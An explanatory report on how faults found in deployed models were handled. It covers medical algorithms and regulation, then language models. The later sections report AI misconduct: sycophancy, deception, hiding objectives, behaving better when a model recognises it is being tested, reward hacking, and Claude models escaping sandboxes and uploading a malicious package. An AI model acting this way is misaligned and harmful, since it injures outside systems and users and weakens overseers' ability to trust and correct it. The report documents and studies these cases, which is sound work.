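The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. Retraining on a better label would have helped many patients, but it made a smaller difference. In models the researchers trained themselves, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

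The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. To try to fix this, the researchers and the company kept the same inputs and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

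That figure comes from a trial on stored records and doesn't measure any change in who received care. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they were setting up an unpaid collaboration with the company to put such improvements into a future version of the product. This is evidence that the manufacturer cooperated and had a plan, but not that it released a new version. Showing that the product changed would require a dated version with the new label and a count of the customers who had installed it, like the counts Epic gave for its sepsis model. Optum publicly put some of the responsibility on users by describing the cost score as only one of several things that should guide the choice of patients.

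The finding clearly caused the trial fix, since the company began the work after the researchers contacted it. The link is less direct for Epic, which says its project began before the critical paper. But there is much stronger evidence that Epic's customers received a better model.

### Why replacement started and why it stalled

Both findings depended on access that most outsiders lack. Michigan's researchers could test Epic's model because their hospital was a customer and had stored its scores. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the commercial scores with patients' health records, and found that patients with the same score weren't always equally ill. A customer may have this access and never use it. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them on their own patients.

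Publicity probably put pressure on Epic, but a private approach with a clear, repeatable analysis was enough to get the maker of the cost score to investigate. Publicity may matter more at the next stage, because customers who haven't heard of a fault have little reason to ask for a new version.

Epic's repair also made switching harder. Hospitals have to train version 2 on their own data, which probably helps it suit them but adds work before they can use it. Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to its own records and train it on about 250,000 encounters. It then ran the model silently for more than five months before considering clinical use. A small hospital may lack the staff for this. Changing the label of the cost score was technically much simpler, since the manufacturer could do it once for everyone.

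A hospital that depends on an alert can't easily experiment with it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals needed live alerts for patient care. Money may also have made hospitals slower to replace the model. An article in the AI Incident Database cites a STAT investigation which found that Epic had paid hospitals up to $1 million to use its algorithms.

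No one was required to retire version 1. Hospitals could use the model without review by the US Food and Drug Administration, and Pew notes that no formal system monitored its safety across sites. Epic could release a better model and leave the old one running, and each customer could decide when to switch. A vendor could prevent much of the delay by announcing an end date for the old version when it releases the new one and helping smaller customers with the local training.

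A hospital that can't yet move to version 2 should test version 1 on its own patients, counting only the scores from before doctors acted. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems in the 2026 study, so it may still be worth keeping at some hospitals. A hospital would lose little early warning by switching it off if it does no better than guessing before the first order, as at Michigan between 2018 and 2020.

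## Reporting the finding and what regulators changed

A company that finds a spurious cue in a medical model it sells may have to tell a regulator, get permission for the repair, or both. Several duties in American and European law apply only when the company changes the product, so repairing a fault can involve more paperwork than leaving it alone.

### When a US manufacturer has to report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. *Reports of corrections and removals*, an FDA rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a manufacturer or importer to send the FDA a written report within 10 working days of starting a correction or removal meant to reduce a risk to health. The same deadline applies to a correction that remedies a violation of device law if the violation may present such a risk.

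According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a correction can be an adjustment or a relabelling, so a new warning in the manual can count even without new software. "Risk to health" covers temporary or reversible harm as well as a reasonable probability of death or serious harm. A detector that misses untreated collapsed lungs clearly presents such a risk. A skin-cancer classifier that responds to surgical ink mostly causes false alarms, but these can lead to unnecessary operations, so it probably presents one too.

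Suppose a manufacturer sells a classifier like that in the United States and learns about the ink. The table shows how the rule applies to what the manufacturer might do next.

| Manufacturer's response | Report of a correction or removal |
|---|---|
| Leaves the product as it is | Not required by this rule |
| Adds a warning about ink to the manual, to prevent unnecessary operations | Required |
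| Retrains the classifier for the same reason | Required |
| Improves the classifier in a way that affects no risk to health | Not required, but the manufacturer must keep a record |

The rule doesn't require the manufacturer to report the discovery of a fault. The 10-day period begins only when the manufacturer starts to correct the fault, even if a medical journal has already published a study of it.

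Other duties begin when a manufacturer learns that something has gone wrong. According to RAPS's guide *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, manufacturers have 30 calendar days to report a death, serious injury or malfunction related to a device, or five working days if the event calls for immediate action. But these deadlines help only if somebody connects the injury to the model. A doctor who removes a harmless mole after a false alarm is unlikely to know that ink caused the alarm. It is also debatable whether such an alarm is a malfunction, since the software is working as its developers built it.

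The manufacturer has some discretion over whether to call a change a correction of a health risk or an ordinary improvement, and Epic described the new version of its sepsis alert as an improvement. A device manufacturer that didn't report a correction would have to record its justification, have a designated person review it, and keep the record for two years beyond the device's expected life. It would also have to show the record to FDA inspectors on request. These requirements are a reasonable safeguard, but they work only if an inspector asks for the record.

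Under the rule, manufacturers can file a report and still deny that the device contributed to any death or serious injury. The duty to report a correction also applies when user error creates the risk. If a doctor draws on a mole before photographing it, against the manual's instructions, the manufacturer still has to report a correction that reduces the resulting risk.

The FDA treats a correction or removal as a recall if it considers the product to violate the law. Users don't always have to stop using a recalled product or return it. The agency evaluates the danger to different groups of patients, with particular attention to those at greatest risk. For the collapsed-lung detector, that should mean judging the harm to patients without a chest drain.

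A recall plan can also include "effectiveness checks", in which the manufacturer contacts some or all of its customers to confirm that they got the notice and acted on it. Hospitals went on using the first version of Epic's sepsis alert for years, and checks like these might have led them to stop sooner.

Manufacturers carry out nearly all recalls voluntarily. The FDA rarely orders a manufacturer to stop distributing a device and to tell users to stop using it, and it can do so only if it finds a reasonable probability of death or serious harm. That power is more likely to apply to a model that misses collapsed lungs than to one that raises false alarms about moles.

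### Permission to change the model

A US manufacturer that reports a correction still generally needs new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Installing a classifier retrained to ignore ink could be such a change.

A manufacturer can avoid the wait with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan as part of an application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in August 2025.

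A plan is most useful if it covers a general kind of repair, because the manufacturer can't list cues that it hasn't discovered. For example, a plan might allow retraining on pictures from more clinics, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above fixed limits. If the manufacturer later learned that the model was using ink as a cue, it could add pictures of marked benign moles. But the plan probably wouldn't cover adding a second program that checks each picture for ink and withholds the score if it finds any, because that is a different kind of change.

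The tests in the plan matter as much as the list of changes. If the manufacturer promises to repeat only its original test, and the test data contains the cue, a good repair may fail that test, as Kina and Petersen's repair could have. A better plan would require results with and without any cue discovered later, and results from new sites.

An approved plan also doesn't excuse the manufacturer from reporting a correction, because the FDA's reporting exemptions don't include repairs made under such a plan. The exemptions cover improvements that don't reduce a health risk, market withdrawals for minor violations or none, routine servicing, and stock that hasn't left the manufacturer's control.

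### Who has no duty to report

The rule on corrections applies to manufacturers and importers. Outside researchers, who found most of the faults in marketed products described so far, can report a problem voluntarily but have no duty to. The rule would not have required the Heidelberg dermatologists or Obermeyer and colleagues to tell a regulator.

The rule doesn't apply to software that isn't legally a device. The US legal definition of a device excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. One condition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the exclusion wouldn't cover a mole classifier or a detector of collapsed lungs.

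The exemption is easiest to defend when a doctor can check the reasoning in practice. Hospitals could use Epic's first sepsis model without FDA review. Its formula was readable, but a doctor who gets an alert in the middle of a shift is unlikely to examine every weight behind it.

The FDA's interpretation of the exemption can change without a new law. The agency replaced its 2022 guidance on decision-support software on 6 January 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. A developer can't assume that an earlier judgement about whether its product is exempt still holds.

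### European duties and dates

In the EU, where FotoFinder sells Moleanalyzer pro, the main law on medical devices is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). It requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to national authorities, as well as any corrective action they take on products already in use to prevent such incidents. An incident can count as serious even if nobody was hurt, as long as it might have led to serious harm. A collapsed lung that software missed but a radiologist caught could therefore count.

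The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Developers will have to examine their data for biases and correct or withdraw any system that doesn't comply with the Act. These duties are directly relevant to spurious cues, but they don't yet apply to medical devices.

The AI Act's original date for AI in medical devices was 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and moved that date to 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The date was moved partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one standard published by then,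 on quality management.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that most of the Act's high-risk rules should no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Council and the Parliament rejected this in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, so medical devices remain fully within the Act.

Two further changes could narrow what manufacturers have to do. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's duties it will limit because other product laws already give equal or better protection. The EU is also revising its device law, and the Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a report from the Council of the EU.

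The treatment of older products gives manufacturers an incentive to leave faults in place. Cooley explains that if a type and model of system is lawfully on the market before the new rules apply, the manufacturer can keep selling it without the additional duties as long as its design stays materially the same. A significant design change after that date brings the system under the full rules. So a manufacturer that rebuilds a classifier in 2029 to remove its reliance on ink may have to meet every requirement for high-risk systems, while a competitor that leaves the same fault in an older product may not.

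The device regulation still prohibits ignoring a dangerous fault, but a manufacturer might prefer a warning in the manual to a thorough repair. The EU could reduce this incentive with a simpler route for changes meant only to remove a known fault. Manufacturers also have a good reason to look for spurious cues before August 2028.

### Scanners, hospitals and a ruler in the FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what applicants should submit to market a device that uses AI. In a passage that closely resembles research on spurious cues, the agency warns that a model can learn image features that are unique to particular scanners, groups of patients or clinical sites but have little to do with the patient's condition. The agency gives two examples of confounding in images, one where all the diseased cases come from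 the same instrument and another where the pictures of melanomas include a ruler.

The FDA also says that an ordinary test can miss the problem. If the validation data have the same confounders as the development data, it may be "particularly difficult to identify the spurious correlations" behind the correct predictions, as happened with the COVID-19 detectors.

The draft asks applicants for several kinds of information that could help a reviewer find a cue:

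- the names of the sites that supplied the training and test data, and the dates of collection;
- the equipment and conditions under which staff collected the data;
- an explanation of why the test counts as a robust external validation, with test data that generally come from different sites than the training data;
- results for important subgroups, including different sites and types of equipment;
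- any checks on the quality of the input, and the known limitations of the model.

The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. It also wants applicants to justify using foreign data, because patients and medical practice may differ from those in the United States.

These requests would probably have exposed the hospital effect that Zech and colleagues found. A reviewer who saw how much the share of pneumonia films differed between the two training hospitals would have good reason to ask for separate results for each. Testing at three new sites might not expose reliance on chest drains, though, because all three would use them. Subgroup results would help only if somebody had recorded which patients had drains. The list would be stronger with an insertion test for any cue a reviewer could reasonably suspect, and with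 separate results for the patients whose treatment depends on the answer.

The draft shows that the FDA takes spurious cues seriously, but it doesn't identify the findings that persuaded the agency. The FDA cites no study for the ruler example. In the same passage, it cites a 2019 magazine article by Karen Hao in *MIT Technology Review* for the general statement that AI bias is well documented. The ruler example is consistent with Winkler and colleagues' 2021 study of scale bars, but also with other work on skin pictures, and its source can't be determined from the dates alone.

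The FDA wrote in its notice announcing the draft that it based the recommendations on its experience reviewing AI devices and on current regulatory research, so its reviewers may have seen such faults in confidential applications. Published studies probably also contributed, but the evidence of their influence is weaker than in the care-management case, where the manufacturer began its trial fix after the researchers contacted it.

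The FDA had still not finalized the guidance 21 months after issuing the draft. It released the draft on 7 January 2025, asked for comments by 7 April, and put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version moved to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which the agency published in October 2026.

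Even the final guidance won't be binding, and applicants will be able to use another approach that satisfies the law. It is still useful because companies can use it to anticipate reviewers' questions, which most would rather answer in the application than wait to be asked. But the guidance applies to new applications, so it won't by itself remove a cue from a model that hospitals already use.

### The rule on discriminatory tools

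Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers both AI and simple flowcharts used to support clinical decisions.

McDermott Will & Emery's legal guide, *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, explains that since 1 May 2025 hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. HHS declined to make developers strictly liable in place of users, so a hospital can't defend itself simply by blaming the vendor.

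When HHS judges whether an organisation made reasonable efforts, it can consider the organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as intended, whether it had a process for evaluating the tool, and whether the developer had warned about possible discrimination. McDermott Will & Emery add that hospitals may learn of a risk from the press or from peer-reviewed studies. A published finding can therefore have legal consequences for hospitals that it doesn't have under the FDA's rule on corrections. A hospital that kept using a score after a prominent study had found the score biased would have trouble arguing that it had made reasonable efforts.

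The rule addresses the kind of harm Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019, when a score based on cost made Black patients look healthier than they were. The study came first and was widely known, so it may well have contributed to the rule, but the timing alone can't show how much. HHS widened its original term, "clinical algorithms", to include flowcharts and clinical guidelines, which suggests it had broader concerns than one commercial score.

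The duty to identify tools is also poorly suited to that case. The bias came from the proxy label, so a hospital that searched only for tools that use race as an input would have missed the score. The duty could still have covered the score because of other inputs, such as age or sex, but examining those inputs wouldn't have led anyone to the problem.

The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* criticises this gap. The group, which campaigns for access to health care, wants the duty to cover every tool in use, because bias can occur whatever the inputs are. It also warns that an organisation may delete a sensitive input and assume this solves the problem. Amsterdam's welfare model was biased even though it did not use nationality as an input.

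In its introduction to the rule, HHS cautions hospitals about tools known to use indirect measures of these characteristics. The National Health Law Program argues that this warning belongs in the rule itself. That would be an improvement, though a small hospital might struggle to test every tool it uses. A sensible compromise would be to require developers to supply results by group, which the hospital could compare with its own.

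In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the provisions of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The rule's other prohibitions remain in force, so the section on decision-support tools should have survived, although it no longer protects against discrimination based on gender identity. The association LeadingAge reports that HHS published a notice about the decision on 2 June 2026.

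Most spurious cues fall outside the rule. Surgical ink has no connection to a protected characteristic, and a sepsis alert that relies on antibiotic orders may be equally unhelpful for everyone. The rule matters when a cue harms one group more than another, as when a detector of fluid around the lungs uses age as a shortcut.

### Disclosure in health records software

Another federal rule was meant to give hospitals some of the information they need to judge a tool. It requires developers of federally certified health records software to give users information about how any predictive tools they supply with it were developed and tested. McDermott Will & Emery report that these requirements took effect on 31 December 2024.

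Epic's customers could already see that the first version of the sepsis alert used antibiotic orders, which shows the limits of disclosure. A description of the training label would also have been useful.

The federal health-technology office that wrote the disclosure rules has since proposed to cut them. The argument for this is that long technical descriptions take effort to produce and few doctors read them. But hospitals are accountable for discriminatory tools under Section 1557, and cutting disclosure would make it harder for them to find out what they are using. If the government wants shorter documents, it could keep the few items that help most in finding a spurious cue: the inputs, the label, the training sites and the results at other sites.

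### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are the most visible record of what happens after a fault is found in a marketed device. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%), counting each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event.

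The table gives the causes that manufacturers reported. The four groups add up to 180 events.

| Cause | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazards | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazards | 13 | 76,257 |

A recall caused by a spurious cue would most likely appear among the 109 diagnostic or measurement errors, which make up 60% of the events. But that group could also include ordinary programming mistakes and faulty sensors, so 109 is not an estimate of how many recalls involved a spurious cue. Recalls for physical and biochemical hazards may have nothing to do with the model, since many "AI devices" are machines with an AI function.

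Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) occurred within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared through the same route. That route, 510(k), doesn't require a prospective test on people. At the end of the study, 108 recalls (59.3%) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Lee and colleagues also compared devices by whether the FDA's public summaries reported any clinical validation. Recalled devices without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those tested in prospective trials. After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of any recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

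This is a good reason to test devices before sale, but it doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Devices sold without clinical tests may differ from tested ones in other ways, and some manufacturers may have done tests that aren't in the summaries.

The difference between publicly traded companies and others was larger still. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events, and their adjusted odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hurried launches, and call for further study. Alternatively, large companies may have more customers who notice faults and more staff who report them. If so, a small company's low recall count would be weaker evidence that its devices work well.

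To reduce early failures, they propose requiring prospective tests, or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Expiry would be particularly useful for spurious cues because it would give the manufacturer a reason to look for faults after the sale and reduce the advantage of leaving an old model unchanged. The confirming data would have to include cases where a suspected cue points to the wrong answer, or a model that relies on the cue could pass again.

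The study leaves out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls. This matters because an update is the obvious way to repair a model. If a manufacturer retrained its classifier to ignore ink and described the new version as a performance improvement, the repair would not appear among the 182 events.

Manufacturers' reports to the FDA are more informative than these broad categories because each must describe the events that led to the correction. The public can request copies with trade secrets removed. The FDA could make such faults much easier to count by adding a category for models that relied on an irrelevant feature of the input. It would also need to ask manufacturers how they found each fault to learn whether interpretability, outside testing or a hospital complaint had led to the repair.

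## What language-model developers did after finding an unwanted cue or trait

Language models can pick up an unwanted cue from the way developers score their answers. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or a reward model, which is a second model trained to score answers. The grader's score is a proxy label for a good answer, much as cost was a proxy label for illness in the care-management score. If a reward model scores flattering answers slightly higher whatever their quality, the language model will learn to flatter.

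*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector as an earlier case of a model giving the right outputs for the wrong reasons. The parallel is close, but the problem can be worse in a language model, because it writes its own answers and can add whatever the reward model scores highly to every one, while a pneumonia detector can respond to a hospital's marker only when the marker is on the film. Scoring new answers with the same reward model won't reveal the problem, just as a random test split doesn't reveal that a detector relies on a hospital marker.

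### A fault planted on purpose

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether investigators could find an unwanted trait that the company had deliberately trained into a model. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They trained the model on made-up documents describing the biases, and then trained it to exploit all but five of them. The model exploited those five too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

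Four teams who didn't know about the aim then investigated the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and didn't find it. The successful teams combined several methods. Some used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features, and found features related to reward-model biases. Teams also searched the training data and found the documents that described the biases. The researchers also found that the model could reveal its aim when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, because it had learned to hide the aim mainly when answering as an assistant.

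A natural fault would probably be harder to find than the one these teams found. They knew that something was wrong, and the training data contained written descriptions of it, which developers would not have for a real reward model's biases.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it, and better training against confession made auditing harder still. The 2025 model had learned about the biases from synthetic documents, so it may have been one of the easier kinds to audit. The automated investigator's most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model being audited, so good behavioural testing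 may often find a trait before anyone examines the model's internals.

### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

The best-known withdrawal of a language model over an unwanted trait began with users' reactions and OpenAI's own monitoring. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

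OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had looked good separately worked badly together. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward depends on how much weight each signal gets:

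| Weights (primary signal, user ratings) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Neither signal has changed, but with the second set of weights, training favours flattery.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but the measures included the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had gone into training. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

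By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI plainly withdrew the newer version because it had found the problem, but it doesn't mention interpretability in its account of how it did so.

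OpenAI rolled back the update far faster than Epic replaced its sepsis alert. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the previous version, so it could switch everyone back without asking customers to install anything. Users did lose the update's improvements, including more recent data and better use of memory.

After restoring the old version, OpenAI still had to fix the training that had gone wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. In the longer account, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even if user tests looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

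### A model OpenAI did not release

Seventeen months later, OpenAI did block a release over the model's behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was also more deceptive than the previous version.

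This finding came from behavioural tests, and nothing in the reports suggests that interpretability contributed. The test results were probably the main cause of the decision, because Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave them as the reason. OpenAI was also under outside pressure, because one of its agents had gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June and others had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Without those incidents, the company might have been more willing to release the model with a warning.

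OpenAI's rules had also changed since 2025. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. In September 2026, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing misalignment, along with six reports from the previous six months. A scheme like this could cover a discovery before any repair begins, which the FDA's rule on corrections doesn't, but OpenAI wrote this one for itself.

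In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The objection is fair, because a company can change its own standard when a competitor releases something better, and outsiders can't easily check whether a model that passes is better than one that failed.

OpenAI said it would work on making its next models safer instead of releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the next pair in November. The cancellation kept GPT-6.1 Astra from users, but it is less clear whether OpenAI fixed the underlying problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the new Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, not a test result,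 but it matches what one would expect if training still rewarded the grader's preferences.

### Looking inside Claude before release

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about using interpretability to assess models before release. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report released with the model, was Anthropic's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network works internally. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes several such methods as practical tools for assessing the model.

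Sonnet 4.5 often wrote during testing that it thought it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers found internal representations connected with this recognition and reran the tests with them suppressed. Misbehaviour increased somewhat, so the recognition had made the model look better than it was. Under most of the suppressions, though, the model still behaved better than its predecessor, and Anthropic released it.

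The finding also affected later training. Anthropic removed parts of Claude Opus 4.5's training that had unintentionally encouraged this kind of reasoning. Interpretability may not deserve much credit for that change, since anyone reading the model's answers could see the remarks about tests. It mainly helped estimate how much recognizing a test affected the model's behavior, much as an insertion test does for a visible cue.

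Højmark and colleagues summarise later results from Anthropic that would have been hard to get from the text alone. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was representing a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers steered the model's activations away from the grader representation, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

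The steering experiment is important because it shows that the model uses the representation and doesn't just encode it. The lower reward suggests that some of the model's score came from attending to the grader, although steering could also have lowered the reward by disrupting the network in other ways.

Anthropic released both models despite these findings. The effect on training is clear only within the steering experiment, and that experiment doesn't show that Anthropic used this kind of steering to produce the released model.

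### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests in which a model has to retrieve a secret "flag" from a target computer. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found a fourth in August.

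At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment in September. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model dismisses evidence against continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. These are traits rather than spurious cues, but the investigation raised the same problem of working out what the model's behaviour depended on.

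In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as coming from real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

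The researchers then ran a test very close to an insertion test. They returned to the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, added evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) stayed at about 45%. The model's stated belief was therefore a poor explanation of its actions. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

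A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Warnings in a manual are also less effective when people read them long before they act.

Anthropic's case against Mythos 5 would be nearly as strong without the evidence from interpretability. One tool turns a network's activations into written explanations. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called the environment simulated, these explanations suggested it was real. But the explanations can include made-up details, and Anthropic concluded only that the results "weakly" suggest a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. The company says it trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

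Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and in its system card for Mythos 5 the company had rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since added simulated versions of the incidents to its standard tests, and the two models' results on these differ clearly. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action in a security exercise, and the share in which it tried to leave its sandbox during other coding work.

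| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models do better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but a rate of about a third is still high. That rate may overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. When the newest models took severely harmful actions, their output had always correctly described the environment as simulated. That also makes it hard to predict what they would do on the real internet.

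The incidents clearly caused the new tests. They also led to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR and to tighter security for training and evaluation, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers. It is less clear that they caused the better behaviour. Biased reasoning had generally been declining across Anthropic's released models, and the company found no single root cause for it in Mythos 5. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, so they may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still reports some biased reasoning, though less than in older models.

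Anthropic suspects that the differences between models in sandbox escapes come mainly from reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that reward hacking can cause such behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. It still gives Anthropic a reason to remove exploitable exercises from training, which Anthropic says it is doing.

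### Repairs that use internal features

Developers can also try to correct an unwanted trait through the model's internal representation of it. Three methods from 2025 do this at different stages. Their published results come from experiments, not from documented repairs of released models.

**Persona vectors.** Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes a way to find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. The developer supplies a description of the trait, and another model writes instructions that encourage or discourage it. The developer then compares the average activations:

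**v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it**

Subtracting a multiple of v from the models' activations during use reduced the trait but also made the models worse on a test of general knowledge. Projecting out a cue's direction similarly damaged the image classifiers.

Preventative steering does the opposite, and does it during training. The developer replaces the activations h with

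**h′ = h + αv**

where α sets the strength, and stops adding the vector once training ends. It seems odd to push a model towards sycophancy in order to prevent it, but suppose the training examples call for activations three units further along v than usual. Ordinary training changes the weights to supply those three units. If the developer supplies them instead, the weights have less reason to change, and the model returns to normal when the developer takes the addition away.

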